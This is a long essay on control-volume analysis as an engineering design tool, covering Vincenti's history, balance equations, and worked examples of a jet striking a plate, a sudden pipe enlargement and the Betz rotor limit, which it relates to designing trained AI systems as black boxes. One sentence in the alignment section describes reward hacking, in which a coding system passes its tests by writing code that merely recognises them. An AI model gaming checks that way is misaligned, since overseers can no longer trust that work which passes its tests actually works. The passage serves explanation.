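# Control-volume analysis and theoretical tools for designing black-box systems

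## Vincenti's case and the question it raises about trained AI systems

Engineers use control-volume analysis to find out what a device does to the fluid passing through it, or what the fluid does to the device, without working out the flow inside. They draw an imaginary closed boundary around a pump, a propeller or a bend in a pipe, and add up the mass, momentum and energy that cross it. These quantities obey strict laws, so the totals are often enough to calculate the force on the bend or the power the pump needs. The enclosed region is called the control volume, and its boundary is the control surface. Gray (2008) stresses in *Why the Balance Principle Should Replace the Reynolds Transport Theorem* that the analyst is free to choose the region, which may move, change shape or hold solids as well as fluids, and that choosing it well is an art students have to learn.

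Control-volume analysis is standard undergraduate material. It owes its place in the philosophy of engineering to Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian of technology, who made it his main example of a theory built for design. "Control-Volume Analysis: A Difference in Thinking between Engineering and Physics" appeared in *Technology and Culture* in 1982. Vincenti titled the chapter on the method in his 1990 book, *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, "A Theoretical Tool for Design: Control-Volume Analysis, 1912–1953". The chapter title names the method's function, which is what matters to people who build AI systems by training them. They too have to design devices whose insides they cannot follow, which raises the question of whether they have tools of the same kind.

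### An engineer's account of what engineers know

Vincenti (1917–2019) spent seventeen years in aeronautical research before he wrote any history. According to Corn's *Walter G. Vincenti* (2026), he earned a mechanical engineering degree at Stanford in 1938 and in June 1940 joined the Ames Aeronautical Laboratory, part of the federal agency that later became NASA. Around 1944 he and his colleagues began to design a supersonic wind tunnel. Stanford recruited him as a professor in 1956, and by the late 1960s he was turning to history. He rejected the common idea that engineering is applied science. Corn writes that Vincenti's own work on high-speed airflow had produced knowledge quite unlike the results of scientific research, and he wanted to know what kind of knowledge it was.

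Vincenti also thought that practice usually comes before theory. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview with the magazine Invention & Technology, he said that one has to look hard for cases in which the theory was well worked out first. His example was thermodynamics, which began with people trying to explain and calculate the performance of steam engines that already ran.

His book sorts design knowledge into six categories, which Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (2025), list as fundamental design concepts, criteria and specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations, and "design instrumentalities" (the procedures, ways of thinking and judgement that designers use). A theoretical tool is a concept, theory or method of calculation that engineers use to design, and its merit depends on how well it serves design. In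 Stacey and colleagues' account, these tools range from pure mathematics, through physical theory in mathematical form and theories of one kind of device, to theories supplemented with ad hoc assumptions. They also include assumptions that engineers may know to be wrong but keep because they are useful.

A theoretical tool must be judged by more than its truth, as Vincenti had found in his own wind tunnel. Vincenti (2001) recalls in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* how his group tested a new theory of supersonic wings. In January 1946, Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology had calculated the drag of triangular wings that thicken to a ridge and thin out again behind it. His calculation assumed that air has no viscosity, and so no friction. It predicted that drag would drop to a low minimum once the ridge was far enough forward, which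 would be a real gain for designers. Vincenti's group built two such wings, one with the ridge halfway along the chord (the distance from front edge to back edge) and one with the ridge at 20 per cent. The wing with the forward ridge had the higher drag.

To find out why, they coated both wings with a mixture that was mainly glycerin, which dries faster under turbulent air than under smooth air. The flow was smooth over about a quarter of the forward-ridge wing and about three quarters of the other. The pressure pattern that gave the forward ridge its low calculated drag had also made more of the flow turbulent. Turbulent air exerts more friction, and the extra friction more than cancelled the gain. A designer who relied on Puckett's theory alone would have picked the worse wing, though the theory was still useful because a designer would need to know the pressure part of the drag.

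Stacey and colleagues complain that Vincenti's scheme has no proper place for methods, meaning explicit statements of the steps that lead to a result, and they want to add a category for them. In their view, guidance on how to use a theoretical tool lies outside the tool itself, and Vincenti seems to assume that engineers know enough mathematics and physics to do without it. Control-volume analysis doesn't fit that reading well. In a passage from his chapter reprinted in LibreTexts' *Preface*, Vincenti commends it as "an explicit method of bookkeeping for the various flow quantities". The laws of mechanics behind it were old, and engineers in the twentieth century mainly gained the procedure. A search for its counterpart in another field therefore has to cover instructions that a competent designer can follow, as well as theorems.

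### From isolated solutions to a textbook method

Vincenti divided the history of the method into four phases, which Gray retells and extends. Before about 1910, people occasionally used control volumes, mostly without saying so and each time for a single problem. Daniel Bernoulli used one in 1738 for a jet of liquid striking a flat plate, Leonhard Euler in 1754 for a turbine, Jean-Charles de Borda in 1766 for the way a jet contracts, and Robert Froude in 1889 for ships' propellers. Engineering textbooks adopted the solutions, but none discussed the technique the solutions shared.

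The second phase, from 1910 to about 1945, was mainly the work of Ludwig Prandtl, who taught at Göttingen, and his students. The earliest paper Vincenti cites from this period is Theodore von Kármán's 1912 analysis of the trail of vortices behind a blunt body. A year later Prandtl published a handbook article that applied control volumes explicitly and systematically to a collection of problems, though still without a general momentum equation. His assistant Oskar Tietjens turned the Göttingen lectures into two books, which appeared in English in 1934 with ten worked problems, including the forces on pipe bends and vanes. The books' equations held only for flow that is steady, at least on average, and for stationary boundaries, and all the problems concerned fluids of constant density.

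Gray finds some of these analyses hard to follow, and points to one drawing in which the control volume does not expose the force to be calculated. A force enters the calculation only if the boundary passes through the place where it acts, so a badly placed boundary omits the force even if the arithmetic is correct.

From about 1945 to 1955, professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did most of the work of generalising the method in the United States. Hunsaker and Rightmire's 1947 textbook derived the control-volume equations for mass, momentum and energy from the known laws for a fixed body of matter, but Gray observes that the rest of the book made little use of them. Ascher Shapiro's 1953 treatise on gas dynamics gave careful derivations for compressible fluids and added versions for angular momentum and the second law of thermodynamics. The dates in Vincenti's chapter title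 match those of von Kármán's paper and Shapiro's treatise.

The last phase was the diffusion of the method. Vincenti cites little for it, and Gray fills it in from textbooks. American engineering schools of the late 1950s and 1960s wanted rigour and generality, and a series of books supplied both. In 1962 Shames derived one equation for an unspecified property and then substituted mass, momentum or energy as required. By 1967 Hansen had an introductory fluid mechanics text that covered control volumes of changing shape. Gray sees no significant advance in this line since. In 2008 he surveyed eight fluid mechanics textbooks, including the five best sellers in the United States, and all of them reached the control-volume equations through the Reynolds Transport Theorem, a formula that converts laws about a body of matter into laws about a region of space. Gray could not find the formula in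 the work of Osborne Reynolds that others cite for it, and considers it an unnecessary step. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare refer students to Vincenti's chapter for the history.

For some 175 years, from Bernoulli's plate to Prandtl's handbook article, individual solutions worked although nobody had set out the general method. A young field with a few working arguments and no general statement of them may be no worse off than hydraulics was in 1889, except that hydraulics had Newton's laws to rely on.

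The accounting idea has since spread well beyond fluids. The textbook that the LibreTexts preface introduces grew out of a course at Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college. It tracks the storage, transport and generation of mass, electric charge, linear and angular momentum, energy and entropy in the same way. Its author remarks that Vincenti's sentences fit this wider approach equally well if one changes the name of the method. They fit because five of the six quantities are conserved, and the sixth, entropy, can grow inside a system but can decrease only by flowing out. It is much less clear which quantities could play this role in an AI system.

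### What a trained system is, and in what sense it is a black box

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that combine a very large number of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative result with zero. A program, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It feeds the network examples, measures how far the outputs are from a target, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model is a network trained in this way to predict the next piece of a text. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

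Reinforcement learning trains a system without target answers. The system acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of action that earned a high reward more likely. Developers commonly use it on language models after the first stage of training, with rewards from human ratings, other models or automatic checks. Training produces a policy, which is the rule by which the system turns what it observes into actions. The designer chooses the network's layout, the data and the reward, but does not write the policy directly.

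Alignment is the problem of getting a policy that does what its designers intend, and also the field that works on this problem. It is difficult partly because the reward is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. For example, a programming system that is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests can earn the reward with code that solves the problem or with code that merely recognises the tests.

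Engineers call a system a black box when they know its inputs and outputs but either do not know its inner workings or leave them out of the analysis. Penn State's course page *Control Volume (Integral) Technique* uses the term for the control volume, because the analyst wants only gross quantities such as total power output and chooses to ignore the details inside. The same page describes the alternative, differential analysis, which solves the equations of motion at every point to obtain the full flow. An engineer who doubts a control-volume result can check it this way, given enough time and computing power.

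A trained model is an unusual kind of black box. Its developer can read every weight, record every intermediate number and replay any calculation, so in that respect the model is far more open than a pump. But the developer has no shorter description of what the weights do together that would predict how the model will act on an untried input. Knowing that one weight is 0.013 doesn't help predict whether the model will give a customer false advice. Running the model shows what it does on one input at a time, and there are far too many possible inputs to run them all. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent, have recovered parts of such a description for some models, but nothing complete enough to design from.

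This difference affects how much each designer can safely ignore. When an engineer leaves out the flow inside a pump, the conservation laws guarantee that conserved quantities balance at the boundary, whatever the fluid does inside. The designer of a trained system has no such guarantee and leaves out the inside because no usable description of it exists.

Can such a designer still reason soundly from the boundary, using only the task, data and reward that go in and the behaviour that comes out? Alignment researchers have arguments of this form. Some infer an ideal decision-maker's incentives from a diagram of its task, or classify how a proxy diverges from the goal when a system optimises the proxy hard. Others ask which policies training tends to favour, test relations that the outputs should satisfy whatever the mechanism, or prove limits on how far past behaviour reveals future behaviour.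 For each argument, we need to establish what, if anything, justifies inferences from the boundary as conservation laws do for the pump, and how much a designer can still conclude if nothing does.

The comparison between control-volume analysis and the tools of alignment is this report's own. A search of research preprints found no author who makes it, though the search was too narrow to rule one out. Two recent works come close. *AI and World Models* (2026) starts from the "Scientist AI" of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a proposed system that would learn theories of the world. It adds an "Engineer AI" that would create a tractable engineering theory of every device it designs, including computer programs. Vincenti would have recognised that aim, but the proposed system creates the theory along with the device, whereas training produces a device without a theory. *Artificial Intelligence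 in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) recommends that engineers anchor the learning systems they deploy in physical laws. This constrains what a model may conclude about pumps and wings but leaves open how to analyse the model itself.

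## Control volumes: the method and three calculations

Newton's laws of motion and the laws of thermodynamics apply most simply to a definite piece of matter, such as a brick. Water in a pump is harder to treat this way because it stretches, folds and leaves through the outlet. Anyone applying Newton's second law to a particular kilogram of it must first know where its boundaries are. In the MIT course notes *Fundamental Laws of Motion for Particles, Material Volumes, and Control Volumes*, Sonin (2003) points out that this looks circular, since the engineer would need the solution before applying the laws that lead to it.

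A control volume avoids the circle because the analyst specifies in advance where its surface is and how it moves, and fluid passes freely through that surface. A material volume, Sonin's term for a fixed lump of fluid, always contains the same particles and takes whatever shape the flow gives it. *Equations of Fluid Motion*, a textbook chapter from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, uses the traditional names for the two viewpoints, Eulerian for a region that stays put while fluid passes through and Lagrangian for one that travels with the fluid.

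### The balance equations

Take any quantity B that one can add up over a region, such as mass or energy. Gray writes the balance for it in words roughly as follows: the rate at which B increases inside equals the net rate of creation inside, plus the net rate at which the flow carries B in, plus the net rate at which B gets in without any flow. In symbols,

dB/dt = G + C + N

where t is time, G is creation, C is what the flow carries in and N is what crosses by other means. Each term is negative if B disappears or leaves. One of Gray's examples is the ozone in a factory building. Electric arcs create it (G), the ventilation carries it in and out (C), and some diffuses through the walls (N).

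The laws of physics fix the creation term. It is zero for mass, and also for momentum and energy if the analyst counts forces, heat and work as transfers from outside. A force transfers momentum from one body to another, so a region gains exactly what its surroundings lose. Sonin differs only in terminology, calling the usual phrase "conservation equation" a bit of a misnomer because a force changes a lump's momentum, and heat and work change its energy, while its mass never changes.

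Sonin derives the law for a whole volume by adding up Newton's second law over every particle in it. The forces between particles cancel in this sum because each comes with an equal and opposite force. Heat and work that pass between neighbouring particles cancel in the same way. An engineer can therefore ignore the eddies inside the volume without making an approximation.

In steady flow nothing changes with time at any fixed point, so dB/dt is zero. If fluid enters and leaves through a few openings, with nearly uniform conditions across each, the balances take these forms:

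| Quantity | Balance for steady flow |
|---|---|
| Mass | Σ ṁ (out) = Σ ṁ (in) |
| Momentum | Σ F = Σ ṁV (out) − Σ ṁV (in) |
| Energy | Q + W = Σ ṁ(e + p/ρ) (out) − Σ ṁ(e + p/ρ) (in) |
| Entropy | Σ ṁs (out) − Σ ṁs (in) = Σ Q/T + S, with S ≥ 0 |

Σ means a sum over all the openings, forces or heat flows. The mass flow ṁ, in kilograms per second, equals ρAV, where ρ is the fluid's density, A the area of the opening and V the speed through it. In the momentum balance, V also has a direction, and F stands for every force that the surroundings exert on the contents: pressure and friction on the surface, gravity, and the pull in any solid that the surface cuts. Q is the rate at which heat enters, and W is the power that shafts and other moving parts supply. Each kilogram carries energy e, which includes its thermal energy, energy of motion V²/2 and energy of height. p/ρ, pressure over density,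 is the work it takes to push a kilogram through the opening. The entropy per kilogram is s, T is the absolute temperature where the heat crosses, and S is the rate at which friction and mixing generate entropy.

The entropy balance is an inequality, so it gives a bound rather than a value. Sonin finds it less useful in dynamics than the other balances, but it lets the analyst reject solutions that satisfy the mass and momentum balances yet could not occur.

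These laws are general and rigorous, and in Sonin's words they "contain more unknowns than equations". The analyst has to supply the missing information from other physical laws, measurements, or assumptions about conditions at the boundary. Any such addition that the balance equations need is a closure assumption. Sonin's procedure ends with a check that the solution is consistent with the approximations used.

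### The transport theorem and Gray's objection

To reach the same equations through the Reynolds transport theorem, textbooks take the lump that happens to fill the control volume at one instant and look again a moment later, when it has drifted. Part of it now sticks out past the control surface, and new fluid has come in behind it. The lump's total of B is therefore the control volume's total, plus what has flowed out, minus what has flowed in. Dividing by the time interval and letting the interval shrink to zero gives the theorem:

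dBₘ/dt = dB/dt + ∮ bρ(v·n) dA

Here Bₘ is the total in the lump, B is the total in the control volume, b is the amount of B per kilogram, and v is the fluid's velocity relative to the control surface. The unit vector n points straight out of the surface, so v·n is the outward speed through a small patch of area dA, and ∮ means the sum over all the patches. If B is momentum, the left side equals the total force by Newton's second law. In steady flow dB/dt is zero, which gives the momentum balance in the table.

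Gray, who had taught introductory fluid mechanics 33 times, gives several reasons for skipping this step. Students already understand the direct balance from counting people in a state or a sports arena. The balance also has a separate term for what crosses the boundary without flow, which reminds students to look for heat conduction and diffusion. Textbooks for chemical engineers have used it since at least 1970, and generations of engineers learned fluid mechanics before the theorem was taught. Gray adds that a fixed lump of fluid is a slightly incoherent idea, because molecules keep moving across its boundary. The earliest use of the theorem's name that Gray knows of is in a 1962 monograph by Rutherford Aris. The 1903 book by Reynolds that others cite as the source contains the balance principle as its Axiom I, so Reynolds has a better claim to the direct balance than to the theorem.

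There is a good case for teaching the direct balance, but it simplifies the logic less than it appears to. To fill in the terms for momentum, Gray needs Newton's second law, which applies to lumps of matter. The theorem proves that the law carries over to a region, and Gray grants that the proof is reassuring. The direct balance does make it easier to see that the accounting is separate from the physics. The accounting holds for anything countable, but it yields a prediction only when a law or a measurement supplies the terms.

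### A jet against a plate

A jet of water with a cross-section of 0.01 m² strikes a flat plate squarely at 10 m/s and spreads out sideways. The control surface cuts across the jet, runs along the wet face of the plate and cuts the sheet of water where it leaves. Water has a density of 1,000 kg/m³, so the mass flow is 1,000 × 0.01 × 10 = 100 kg/s. Each second, the jet brings in 100 × 10 = 1,000 kg·m/s of momentum towards the plate, which is a rate of 1,000 N. The water leaves parallel to the plate, so it carries out no momentum perpendicular to it. The plate must therefore exert a force of 1,000 N on the water, and the water exerts an equal and opposite force on the plate.

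This calculation assumes that the water is at atmospheric pressure where it crosses the boundary, since both the jet and the departing sheet are open to the air. The atmosphere presses equally on the back of the plate, so its effect cancels. The calculation also assumes that the plate is wide enough to turn all the water sideways. If a cup sent the water straight back at 10 m/s, the force on it would be 2,000 N, because the outgoing water would carry momentum in the opposite direction at a rate of 1,000 N.

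If the plate retreats from the jet at 4 m/s, the easiest control volume to use is one that moves with it. Water then enters at 6 m/s relative to the control surface, the mass flow falls to 60 kg/s, and the force is 360 N. Multiplying the force by the plate's speed gives 1,440 watts of useful power.

### A pipe that suddenly widens

Water flows at 4 m/s along a level pipe whose cross-section abruptly becomes four times as large. It enters the wide part as a jet, churns up the slower water around it, and some way downstream fills the pipe at a steady 1 m/s. How much does the pressure rise?

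The momentum balance applies here, but Bernoulli's equation does not, because the flow is full of eddies. Without friction, p + ½ρV² would stay constant along a level streamline, and the pressure would rise by ½ × 1,000 × (4² − 1²) = 7,500 pascals (Pa).

Put one end of the control volume at the last section of the narrow pipe, with area A₁, pressure p₁ and speed V₁, and the other where the flow has settled down, with A₂, p₂ and V₂. The sides follow the inside of the pipe wall, including the ring-shaped face of the step, where the pressure is pₛ. Neglecting friction on the wall, the forces along the pipe give

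p₁A₁ + pₛ(A₂ − A₁) − p₂A₂ = ṁ(V₂ − V₁)

Dividing by A₂ and putting in the numbers gives p₂ = ¼p₁ + ¾pₛ + 3,000 Pa. This is one equation with two unknowns, the downstream pressure p₂ and the pressure on the step pₛ. The usual closure assumption is that the pressure on the step equals the pressure at the end of the narrow pipe, so pₛ = p₁, because the water leaves the narrow pipe in nearly straight lines and pressure varies little across straight streamlines. *Enlargement, Flow and Pressure Change in*, an engineering encyclopaedia entry in Thermopedia, makes this assumption "with reasonable accuracy".

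The pressure then rises by 3,000 Pa, which is 4,500 Pa less than in frictionless flow. The difference is the loss, ½ρ(V₁ − V₂)², which can be calculated without describing the eddies. Since a pascal is a joule per cubic metre, 4,500 joules of mechanical energy in each cubic metre of water become heat, enough to warm it by about a thousandth of a degree.

An error of 1,000 Pa in the step pressure pₛ, however, changes the calculated pressure rise by 750 Pa. If an engineer assumed that the downstream pressure acts on the step, the same balance would give a rise of 12,000 Pa. That is more than frictionless flow allows, and the water would leave with mechanical energy that nothing had supplied. The entropy balance rules out this assumption but doesn't determine the correct step pressure, since any value up to 6,000 Pa above p₁ satisfies it.

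Experiments support the usual assumption. Kindsvater (1961), in *Energy Losses Associated With Abrupt Enlargements in Pipes*, reported 115 tests with six sizes of enlargement and three degrees of wall roughness. In the five smooth-pipe tests at an area ratio of 4.16, close to the example's, the measured loss was about 98 per cent of the computed loss, which included a small allowance for ordinary pipe friction. The largest disagreement was in the roughest pipe at an area ratio of 2.2, where the measured loss in one test was 23 per cent above the computed loss.

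Kindsvater concluded that the formula is adequate for practical use. He noted that its derivation ignores wall friction and uneven velocity, so the resulting errors must either be negligible or offset one another. The tests also used short, smooth nozzles that made the incoming flow even. Kalinske had earlier found that uneven flow upstream affects the loss considerably.

A closure assumption that works for one flow can fail when the flow is reversed. If the water runs from the wide pipe to the narrow one, the momentum term at each end is the same as before, because the direction of travel and the sign of the momentum both reverse. If the pressure on the step were still that of the narrow pipe, the balance would again put the narrow pipe 3,000 Pa below the wide one. The water would then gain 4,500 joules per cubic metre without any source of energy, so the assumption about the step must be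 wrong. *A Unified Theory for the Pressure Change of Sudden Expansions and Contractions* notes that engineers derive the loss from momentum only for expansions and otherwise use empirical coefficients. Its proposed extension to contractions needs coefficients for the velocity and pressure distributions on the boundary. The paper takes these from numerical simulations, so the missing information about the surface comes from calculating the flow inside.

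### The most that a rotor can take from the wind

The third calculation gives a limit on a class of devices. It models a windmill's rotor as an actuator disc, an idealised thin, porous disc of area A that slows the air evenly. The air approaches at speed U, passes through the disc at speed u and has speed w far downstream. The air that passes through the disc fills a stream tube, an imaginary tube with walls that no air crosses, which widens as the air slows.

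The mass flow is ṁ = ρAu. If the pressure far downstream has returned to that of the atmosphere, the momentum balance gives the force on the disc, or thrust, as F = ṁ(U − w). The energy balance gives the power taken from the air as P = ½ṁ(U² − w²). With no losses to friction or swirl, the power also equals the thrust times the speed of the air at the disc, P = Fu. Putting the last three equations together gives

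u = ½(U + w)

so half of the slowing happens before the air reaches the disc. Now let a be the fraction by which the air has slowed at the disc, so that u = U(1 − a) and w = U(1 − 2a). The wind that would pass through an empty circle of area A carries a power of ½ρAU³. The share of it that the rotor takes, the power coefficient, is

P / (½ρAU³) = 4a(1 − a)²

The derivative of the right side, 4(1 − a)(1 − 3a), is zero at a = 1/3 and a = 1. The share is largest at a = 1/3, where it is 16/27, or 59.3 per cent. At a = 1 no air gets through, so the power is zero. In a 10 m/s wind, with air at 1.2 kg/m³, each square metre of rotor can extract at most 356 of the available 600 watts.

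The limit comes from a trade-off. A rotor that hardly slows the air takes little energy from each kilogram, while one that nearly stops the air makes most of the wind go around it. At the optimum, the air leaves at a third of its original speed, having lost eight-ninths of its kinetic energy, but only two-thirds as much air passes through the rotor as would pass through an empty circle of the same size. The rotor therefore extracts two-thirds of eight-ninths, or 16/27, of the kinetic energy that the wind would carry through the empty circle. The derivation doesn't use the number or shape of the blades. Albert Betz and Nikolai Joukowsky both published the result in 1920, and van Kuik (2022) names it after both in *The Actuator Disc Concept*.

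This limit applies only to open rotors. Van Kuik shows that a ring or duct around the rotor adds a force that enters the momentum balance but does no work. If this force points the same way as the thrust, more air flows through the rotor and the power coefficient rises. For open rotors, the result depends on the closure assumptions, above all on the pressure far downstream. Van Kuik compares the theory with experiments and simulations and finds quite good agreement except close to the maximum load. In *Unified Momentum Model for Rotor Aerodynamics Across Operating Regimes*, Liew, Heck and Howland (2024) report that the theory breaks down when *a* is only 10 per cent above the optimum. When *a* exceeds one half, the theory predicts that the air far downstream flows backwards.

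Liew and colleagues dropped the assumption that the pressure recovers and calculated the wake pressure from the equations of frictionless flow. They found a maximum share of 0.5984, about 1 per cent above 16/27, because a rotor can draw a little energy from pressure that returns to the air in the classical theory. So 16/27 is less fundamental than the conservation of mass. Deriving it from the conservation laws also requires assuming that the pressure in the wake equals the pressure outside, though it is nearly right without that assumption.

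Removing a closure assumption usually means supplying something in its place. In *Generalised actuator disk theory*, Bastankhah, Hydon and colleagues (2025) explain that a non-zero outlet pressure adds an unknown, which requires another equation. Liew and colleagues also needed the length of the near wake, and with it a mixing parameter that they estimated from simulations. Bastankhah and colleagues let surrounding air mix into the wake, which requires two coefficients for the rate of mixing. They took one, 0.1, from earlier studies and chose the other, 0.6, because it agreed reasonably well with experiments and simulations.

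A poor replacement can cause a much larger error than the original assumption. *A wind turbine efficiency limit higher than the Lanchester (Betz) limit* (Morton, 2026) assumes that air leaving the rotor recovers the full speed of the wind, partly as swirl, and derives a limit of 78 per cent. But its equations for the far wake omit the swirl, although nothing behind the rotor exerts a torque that could remove it. In van Kuik's analysis, which keeps the swirl, the rotor's performance rises towards 16/27 as the rotor turns faster.

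### Where to draw the surface

The method works because internal forces cancel in pairs, but this also means that a badly placed surface can miss the force the engineer wants. In the jet problem, a surface along the wet face of the plate gives the force of the water on the plate. A surface that encloses the plate and cuts its supporting rod gives the force in the rod. If the surface also encloses the rod and the concrete block that holds it, both forces become internal, and only the force of the ground on the block is left. All three balances are correct, but only the second gives the force an engineer needs to choose the rod.

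The same thing happens in the widening pipe. If we move the surface to the outside of the pipe, so that it cuts through the metal at both ends, the step lies inside the surface. The pressure on the step then drops out of the equation, and the pull in the pipe wall appears instead. This helps an engineer who needs that force to size the bolts at a joint, but one who wants the pressure rise has only swapped one unknown for another. Sonin advises students to run the surface as far as possible through places where they know the conditions, and to say whether it lies on the fluid side or the solid side wherever it follows a wall.

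The natural control surface for the rotor is the stream tube, but the surrounding air presses on its curved sides, so using it requires a proof that this pressure adds no net force. Van Kuik instead uses a very large sphere centred on the rotor. The pressure on the sides of the tube is then internal, and the remaining terms at the sphere vanish or cancel as its radius grows, so the thrust formula can be derived without knowing the tube's shape.

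The pressure on the sides matters again when the control volume covers only part of the stream tube. Bastankhah and colleagues give a formula for the pressure force on the part of the tube upstream of the disc. At the optimum load this force is one-eighth of the thrust, so leaving it out of a control volume that ends at the disc would cause an error of that size. Designers also want to apply the theory ring by ring, since conditions at the tip of a blade differ from those at its root. Van Kuik finds that the results then deviate from the classical theory, because neighbouring rings of air press on one another. These pressures are internal to a control volume around the whole stream tube, but they act on the surface of one around a single ring.

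### What the totals leave out

A surface drawn around the whole device, whatever its shape, can't show where inside the device something happens. In the pipe, it shows only that 4,500 joules per cubic metre turn into heat somewhere between the two ends. Kalinske measured velocities and pressures inside an enlargement and concluded that most of the loss occurs at the edge of the jet, where the jet rubs against the eddying water. Kindsvater measured only total losses and observed that the experiment was not well suited to studying the mechanism. An engineer who wanted to reduce the loss by reshaping the step would need internal measurements like Kalinske's.

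For a similar reason, a control volume cannot determine local stresses. The total force on the plate is 1,000 N, but whether the plate cracks depends on how that force is distributed. Bernoulli's equation, applied to the streamline that comes to rest at the centre of the plate, gives a peak pressure of 50,000 Pa above atmospheric. To exert 1,000 N, the water must therefore press on at least 0.02 m² of the plate, twice the cross-section of the jet. To find the actual distribution, the engineer has to solve for the flow point by point. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University makes the same distinction for a wing, where a control volume is enough to find the total lift but finding the pressure over the surface requires a differential model.

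The rotor calculation gives a performance target but not the shape of a blade that meets it. Classical disc theory gives only the average air speed at the disc. According to van Kuik, it cannot determine how load and air speed vary from hub to tip or around the circle. To design the blade, engineers use the blade element momentum method, which Hermann Glauert developed by coupling the loads on the disc to the loads on the blades. They divide the blade into short pieces, calculate the lift and drag of each from the shape of its cross-section, and match those forces to the momentum that the air loses.

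## What makes a theory a tool for design

Control-volume analysis gives an engineer totals and no picture of the flow inside. Vincenti held that engineers built it into a general theory all the same because of what they had to design. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Physics textbooks of the period left control volumes out, while engineering textbooks made them a standard topic.
2. Engineers had to predict how whole devices would perform, and they could not calculate the flow inside most of them.
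3. The method applies laws that physicists already knew, so no discovery in physics prompted it.
4. The needs of design therefore shaped the theory.

In the passages that LibreTexts reprints, Vincenti writes that engineers, "unlike physicists, are after useful artifacts", and that this aim led them to favour control-volume analysis. If he is right, the form of a good design theory depends on the designer's task, and people who design a different kind of device may need a different form of theory.

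### Whether physicists did without control volumes

One textbook for both engineers and physicists included control-volume analysis, but a later edition for physicists alone dropped it. That fits Vincenti's account, but there is a simpler explanation for the method's absence from physics books. In his textbook survey, *Fluid Mechanics in the Physics Curriculum*, the physicist Christopher Tong recalls that most intermediate mechanics texts of the early 1990s omitted fluids except as a resistance to moving particles. A book without fluids has no use for control volumes, regardless of its author's views on design. The chemical engineer R. Byron Bird complained in 1968 that elementary physics contained almost nothing on fluid flow, heat conduction or diffusion, so his own field had to teach what amounted to a third semester of physics.

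Physics books that do treat fluids are therefore better evidence for Vincenti's view than those that omit them. Slater and Frank published one in 1947, the same year as Hunsaker and Rightmire's engineering text, and Morse and Feshbach published another in 1953, the same year as Shapiro's treatise. All four physicists taught at MIT, as Shapiro did. According to Tong, both physics books derive the equations of motion that hold at each point of the fluid. At MIT, then, physicists set out to describe the motion everywhere in the same years that engineers were working out how to avoid doing so.

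The more serious objection is that physicists argue from conservation laws constantly. Richard Feynman's 1964 lecture *The Flow of Dry Water* derives Bernoulli's equation by marking off a tube of flowing liquid, equating the mass that enters with the mass that leaves, and setting the work done by pressure at the two ends equal to the liquid's gain in energy. This is a control-volume calculation, though Feynman doesn't call it one. He also points out that a conservation theorem gives a lot of information "without our actually having to solve the detailed equations".

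Feynman then turns to Borda's problem of the contracting jet. Water runs out of a tank through an opening of area A at a depth h below the surface. Conservation of energy gives the speed of the jet as v = √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. But the water converges on the opening from all sides, so the jet keeps narrowing after it leaves, and the rate of flow depends on its final area Aⱼ. If the opening is the end of a tube that sticks inwards, the water along the walls hardly moves. The pressure on each patch of wall then balances the pressure on the patch opposite, except on the patch facing the tube, which has no wall opposite it. The unbalanced force is ρghA, where ρ is the density of water, and it must equal the rate at which the jet carries away momentum, ρAⱼv² = 2ρghAⱼ. So Aⱼ is half of A.

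The same argument fails for a plain hole in the wall, because water speeds up along the wall as it nears the hole, and the balances do not determine how much the pressure drops there. *The Flow of Dry Water* gives a measured contraction of 62 per cent for a round, sharp-edged hole and refers to tables of measured values for other shapes. McDonald (2005), in *Vena Contracta*, sets Borda's argument as a physics problem and cites a measured value of about 64 per cent. McDonald also works through Gustav Kirchhoff's solution for a long slot, which gives 61 per cent, but Kirchhoff obtained that figure by solving for the flow.

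Physicists knew and admired the argument, but their books did not teach the procedure. Feynman uses conservation for a few striking cases and moves on to vortices, whereas an engineering student learns to choose a boundary for a device that no book has treated. Vincenti valued the method because it organises knowledge by physical laws rather than by known problems, which helps an engineer recognise a control-volume problem "when met in an unfamiliar disguise". The difference between the professions is not sharp, however. LibreTexts notes that physicists, including Burkhardt in the *American Journal of Physics*, have also called for a systems approach. The first premise is sound if it concerns a general method in ordinary teaching, but false if it means that physicists did not reason this way.

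### Whether the needs of design shaped it

The premise that the flows can't be calculated was true in Prandtl's time but is less true now. Engineers can simulate many of these flows, yet they still learn control-volume analysis, partly because a simulation covers one device at a time. The 16/27 limit applies to every open rotor that meets its assumptions, including rotors not yet designed, and a designer at the start of a project has nothing to simulate. Engineers developed the method partly because they couldn't calculate the interior flow, but it has survived more because it takes little computation and applies to many devices.

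No one seriously disputes that the physics was old, but the conclusion follows only weakly from the premises, because teaching also shaped the theory. Gray connects the engineering schools' demand for rigour with an "engineering science" movement, and quotes Brenkert's 1960 textbook, in whose preface Brenkert promised to develop fundamentals "with a minimum of attention to practical applications". A designer who wants the force on a pipe bend doesn't need one equation for an unspecified property in a region of changing shape. Chemical engineers kept to the direct balance, and Gray suggests that they did so because it is easier to apply to their processes, which often involve several substances in several phases. In chemical engineering, then, the designer's task did influence the form of the theory.

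Engineers thus wanted a general method, and kept it, because they needed it for design, but much of its later generality came from teaching. This thesis is weaker than Vincenti's, but it doesn't undermine his main point that people can develop a theory for a use without discovering anything new about nature. Vincenti calls such work engineering science. Researchers carry it out much as scientists do, but their goal is practical. He borrows a test from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, for whom a "systematic technology" can grow like a pure science but would lose all interest if the devices it serves stopped being useful.

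The philosopher Joseph Pitt (2001), in an essay also called *What Engineers Know*, goes further and argues that engineering knowledge is more reliable than scientific knowledge. He reasons that scientific claims depend on theories, which get replaced, while a handbook of material stresses works anywhere if the user allows for the circumstances. Control-volume analysis doesn't fit this contrast well, because its reliability comes from laws that scientists established. The proviso about circumstances is also important, since a contraction of 62 per cent is dependable for a sharp-edged hole but wrong for an inward tube. An engineer needs a theory or an experiment to find out which circumstances matter.

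### How an experiment assesses a tool

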